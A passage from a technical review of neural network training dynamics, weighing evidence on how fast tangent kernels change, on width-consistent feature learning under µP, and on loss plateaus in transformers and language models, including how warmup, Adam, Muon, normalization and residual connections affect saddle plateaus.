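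Lee and colleagues measured the root-mean-square gap between the two models' test outputs and found it smaller with the network's own initial kernel than with the infinite-width one. In a network of width $w$, training changes the kernel by order $1/w$, but the random initial weights already put it about $1/\sqrt w$ away from its infinite-width limit. Leaving out constants, these are 0.0005 and 0.02 at a width of 2,048. A network can therefore be lazy while its kernel still differs noticeably from the infinite-width one.

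The setup favoured the theory. The residual network had 1,024 channels, whereas an ordinary ResNet-18 starts with 64, and the ReLU network had eight neurons per layer for every training example. Lee and colleagues also chose learning rates small enough for gradient flow to be a good approximation. The ReLU network's rate was about 0.000005 in the usual convention, which divides their rate by the width. These experiments show that some networks of manageable size train as the kernel limit predicts, but leave open whether networks tuned for good results do too.

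### The first epochs of an image classifier

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, studied networks with ordinary training settings. Their main example was ResNet20, a 20-layer residual network, which they trained on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. To compare the kernel matrices $K$ and $K'$ at two times, they used

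$$S = 1-\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(KK'^{\top})}{\|K\|\,\|K'\|},$$

which is zero when the two matrices have the same shape, whatever their sizes. The kernel's velocity is this distance over 0.4 epochs, divided by the elapsed time.

The velocity started high, fell within two or three epochs, and then settled at a low value. The slowdown also appeared in a run with a constant learning rate, so later cuts to the rate do not explain it.

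Fort and colleagues call the first phase chaotic because of a second experiment. They copied a partly trained network, trained the copies on different random batches, and calculated the error along the straight line between the copies' final weights. When they made the copies in the first two or three epochs, the error rose to a barrier in the middle of the line, so the copies ended up in different regions of low loss. Copies made later ended up in the same region. The barrier and the kernel's velocity declined together.

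In a third experiment, they trained the network normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its first-order expansion at that point, and trained only the linear model from then on. Switching at epoch 0 gives the usual kernel model. Switching after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the kernel model's error. Switching between epochs 30 and 90 (15% to 45% of the way through) gave about the same error as 200 epochs of full training. They stopped each linearized run where its test error was lowest, which slightly understates the linear models' error.

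The kernel keeps changing throughout training, and a slow drift over almost 200 epochs can add up to a large distance. But the first three epochs, only 1.5% of the run, contain the fastest movement and a large part of the improvement. From each checkpoint, Fort and colleagues trained both the linear model and, at a very low learning rate, the full network. The full network did better only from checkpoints in the first few epochs. After those epochs, a kernel taken from the partly trained network and held fixed therefore describes slow training quite well. The approximation is worst from the initial weights, where premise 1 requires it to hold.

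This is compatible with the early linear phase that Hu and colleagues found, which might last only around ten steps at an ordinary learning rate. Fort and colleagues' kernel measurements were 0.4 epochs apart, which would be about 156 steps with batches of 128 images, a common size. Such a phase could therefore begin and end between two measurements.

The results are strong evidence for the weaker reading of premise 4, and Fort and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a wide residual network and a simple convolutional one. But the results provide little evidence about the stronger reading, because the distance $S$ ignores the kernel's size, and in a linear network the kernel's growth ends a plateau. In the two-weight network with one training example, the kernel can grow ten-thousandfold while $S$ stays at exactly zero.

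### Agreement across widths

If the kernel changes this much, the kernel limit is a poor model of these networks, but another infinite-width limit could still work. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues tested this in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) by training the same architecture at many widths under µP, the scaling that lets features change even in the infinite-width limit. The table gives the widths beyond which the loss curves nearly coincided.

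| Data | Network | Width | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, about 5 million small images | ResNet-18 | 128 | One pass |
| ImageNet, about 1 million photographs | ResNet-18 | 512 | Four passes |
| Wikitext-103, text from Wikipedia | Four-layer transformer | About 4,000 | One pass |

Sufficiently wide networks had similar average losses and also gave similar outputs on individual test examples. On CIFAR-5m, their early losses rose and fell together from batch to batch. On the harder tasks, narrow networks kept up with wide ones at first and then fell behind, and the wider a network was, the longer it kept up. A GPT-2-style language model showed the same pattern.

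If each increase in width changes the curves less than the last, the networks are probably approaching µP's feature-learning limit and are already close to it. Vyas and colleagues also found evidence against the kernel limit. They set up a small convolutional network so that µP and the kernel scaling coincide at width 128. Widening the network under µP made it learn slightly faster, while widening it under the kernel scaling made it learn more slowly and made its kernel less aligned with the targets. The width-128 network belongs to both families, but its early training is much closer to the µP limit than to the kernel limit.

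Nobody trained an infinitely wide network here, so agreement between finite widths is only a proxy for agreement with the limit. This agreement also weakens during training. Late in training on ImageNet and Wikitext-103, the loss approached its large-width value as a power of the width $w$, with an exponent that depended on the task, whereas the standard theory of corrections to the mean-field limit predicts $1/w$ for every task. Networks of different widths can share a loss curve whether or not it has a plateau, so the result is not evidence for or against saddles.

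Most practical networks do not use µP. Haas and colleagues partly fill this gap by studying the standard scaling with cross-entropy. They trained fully connected networks up to a width of 16,384 and language models up to a width of 4,096, or 1.4 billion parameters. Their theory's predictions of how feature changes scale with width were already accurate at a width of about 512. With learning rates proportional to $1/\sqrt w$, the features of the first layer change by only about $1/w$, so very wide networks with the standard scaling are lazy in the first layer but not in the middle layers.

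There is less evidence on depth than on width. Yao and colleagues found that residual networks on CIFAR-10 approached their limit as depth grew. But Vyas and colleagues varied only the width, and there seems to be no equally broad comparison across depths for language models.

### Transformers and language models

Direct measurements of the tangent kernel in transformers are few and small in scale. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained a small vision transformer on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, using full gradient descent and squared loss. They tracked the overlap between the kernel and the labels, the same measure that Atanasov and colleagues used. The overlap rose in stages, while the sharpness was falling back from its stability limit. Between steps 130 and 425, the sharpness fell during three short periods totaling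 55 steps, and the overlap rose by 0.021 over those periods. Over the other 240 steps, the overlap fell by 0.010.

Larger learning rates left the final kernel more aligned with the labels in this network, a fully connected network and a two-layer linear network. Jiang and colleagues used the linear network to explain the effect. Practical networks therefore resemble linear ones in this respect, but the shared behaviour depends on large steps and would disappear under gradient flow. The plateaus in premise 3 are a separate similarity.

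*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the kernel of a larger vision transformer over 800 epochs. The kernel changed sharply in the first 50 epochs and looked constant from about epoch 219. This fits the pattern of fast then slow change that Fort and colleagues found, although the measurement covers only ten training inputs.

Plateaus are easier to find, at least in small transformers. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence of 16, modulo 17. The loss hardly moved between steps 50 and 150, then fell abruptly. During the plateau, the model's attention gradually shifted towards the right positions, so the network was making progress that the loss did not show, much as in silent alignment.

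They also intervened to find the bottleneck. Multiplying the attention scores at the right positions by ten from the start made training faster. Loading fully trained attention weights and retraining the later layers removed the plateau, but loading the trained embeddings or feed-forward layer instead did not. Consistent with these experiments, *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) proves that, in a simplified transformer, solutions that use too little of the preceding text are nearly stationary points of the loss. The proof covers the shape of the loss but not the path that training takes.

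During the plateau, the hidden representations at different positions in Gopalani and Hu's model became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. They looked for the same collapse in early checkpoints of public language models. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, it was 0.93 at step 150 and had fallen to 0.43 at step 600.

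These are large changes in the hidden representations of real language models within the first few hundred steps, and the kernel limit does not allow for them. Some of the similarity may come from the test itself. Gopalani and Hu compared representations of text the models had just generated, and models early in training often repeat a single token, or word piece. Sampling the text at random gave similar results, so this explanation is less likely. The nearly parallel representations also resemble the rank-one path a linear network takes from the origin, but Gopalani and Hu do not establish what causes the collapse.

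Nobody appears to have published a record of the tangent kernel during the first few thousand steps of pretraining a language model with billions of parameters. Such calculations are becoming feasible. *The Global Empirical NTK* (2026) computes a version of the kernel for trained Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, and two independent methods agree to within 0.01%, but it does not track the kernel during training. The evidence for early feature learning at current scale therefore comes from representations and scaling behaviour, while the evidence for saddles comes from much smaller models.

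### What common training practices do to the plateau

A practical network could show no plateau because the theory does not apply to it, or because some training practice removes or hides the plateau. It could also plateau for reasons unrelated to saddles.

Warmup raises the learning rate gradually from near zero. Under gradient flow, this only changes how fast the network moves along the same trajectory. If the rate rises linearly over $T$ steps, the first $k$ steps are equivalent to $k^2/(2T)$ steps at the full rate, so the first tenth of the warmup contributes only 1% of its total progress. Warmup therefore lengthens a real plateau and can also create an apparent one, since even a network with a fixed kernel will start with a flat loss curve. Plotting the loss against the cumulative learning rate instead of the step count corrects for this.

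**Adaptive optimizers** can remove the linear network's plateau. The plateau occurs because small weights produce small gradients, and optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient to keep step sizes roughly constant. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, analyzed Muon, an optimizer that has sped up the training of large models. Muon sets all the singular values of each update to the same size. In a two-layer linear network whose layers have aligned with the task, both layer strengths therefore grow by the learning rate $\eta$ at every step. A mode that starts near zero reaches strength $(\eta k)^2$ after $k$ steps and finishes when this equals $s$.

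With $\eta=0.01$, a mode of strength 1 takes 100 steps and a mode of strength 3 takes 173. The weaker mode finishes first, the reverse of the order under gradient descent, and starting from smaller weights no longer adds a long delay. Rhee and colleagues support this account with calculations and simulations but do not prove it rigorously. Progress can still be slow at first in deeper networks. If six layers grew in the same way, a mode of strength 1 would have strength $(\eta k)^6$ after $k$ steps, and would still be below 10% of its final strength after 68 of its 100 steps.

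Gopalani and Hu's transformer plateaued with Adam as well as with stochastic gradient descent. Adaptive steps compensate for a small gradient, but not for one that lacks a useful direction. A smooth loss curve under Adam is therefore weak evidence against saddles, and small weights alone probably don't explain a plateau that occurs under Adam.

**Normalization layers** rescale the signals inside a network to a standard size. If such a layer directly follows a weight matrix, multiplying the matrix by $0.01$ leaves the output unchanged and makes the gradient 100 times larger. Small weights there no longer slow learning, so this part of the plateau disappears. However, normalization does not remove the effect of small weights in every product. In Gopalani and Hu's model, it acts on the input to the attention layer, which then multiplies four trained matrices together, and each matrix's gradient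 still depends on the size of the other three. Early kernel change does not seem to depend on normalization. Fort and colleagues repeated their linearized training without it to check that it was not responsible for their results.

Residual connections remove the extra waiting time that comes with depth. Suppose each block adds the product of two matrices to its input. For one mode, the network computes $\prod_\ell(1+v_\ell u_\ell)$, where $u_\ell$ and $v_\ell$ are the strengths of the two matrices in block $\ell$. If all the strengths are tiny, the other blocks still pass the signal through undiminished, so the gradient for $v_\ell$ is proportional to $u_\ell$ alone. The origin is still a saddle, but a network with any number of blocks leaves it exponentially, as a two-layer network does. If each block contains a single matrix, the saddle at the origin disappears, as in the networks that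 Arora and colleagues started near the identity.

Residual connections don't help with every task. In a transformer, they carry information forward at each position, but only attention moves it between positions. This may be why Gopalani and Hu's model stalled despite its residual connections, and it fits their finding that attention was the bottleneck.

Averaging the loss over many tokens hides abrupt drops in the loss on individual tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. The loss on a typical token stayed high, dropped over a short period and then levelled off, closely following a sigmoid. The same token dropped at similar times in runs with different random seeds. Many tokens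 dropped early and progressively fewer dropped later, so the total loss followed a smooth power law. Wang and colleagues could reconstruct the slope of the total loss from the distribution of these times and one average shape for the drop. Kangaslahti and colleagues had found hidden transitions of this kind only in much smaller models.

Sigmoidal curves for single tokens are weaker evidence of saddles than they appear. Under squared error, a fixed kernel rules out a plateau followed by a drop in the total training loss, but not in the loss on one example. For instance, if the earlier kernel has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and the two examples start with errors of $1$ and $-2$, the first error follows $\tfrac12(3e^{-t}-e^{-3t})$. This is flat at $t=0$ and falls fastest at about $t=0.55$, while the total loss falls steeply from the start. A long plateau would require a much more precise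 cancellation, so a fixed kernel is unlikely to explain all of these curves. Wang and colleagues use the sigmoid as a convenient summary and do not claim that tokens obey the logistic equation. Their power law also holds only after an initial transient, and the learning rate was still rising during the first 10% of training, so the fits are least informative about the first steps.
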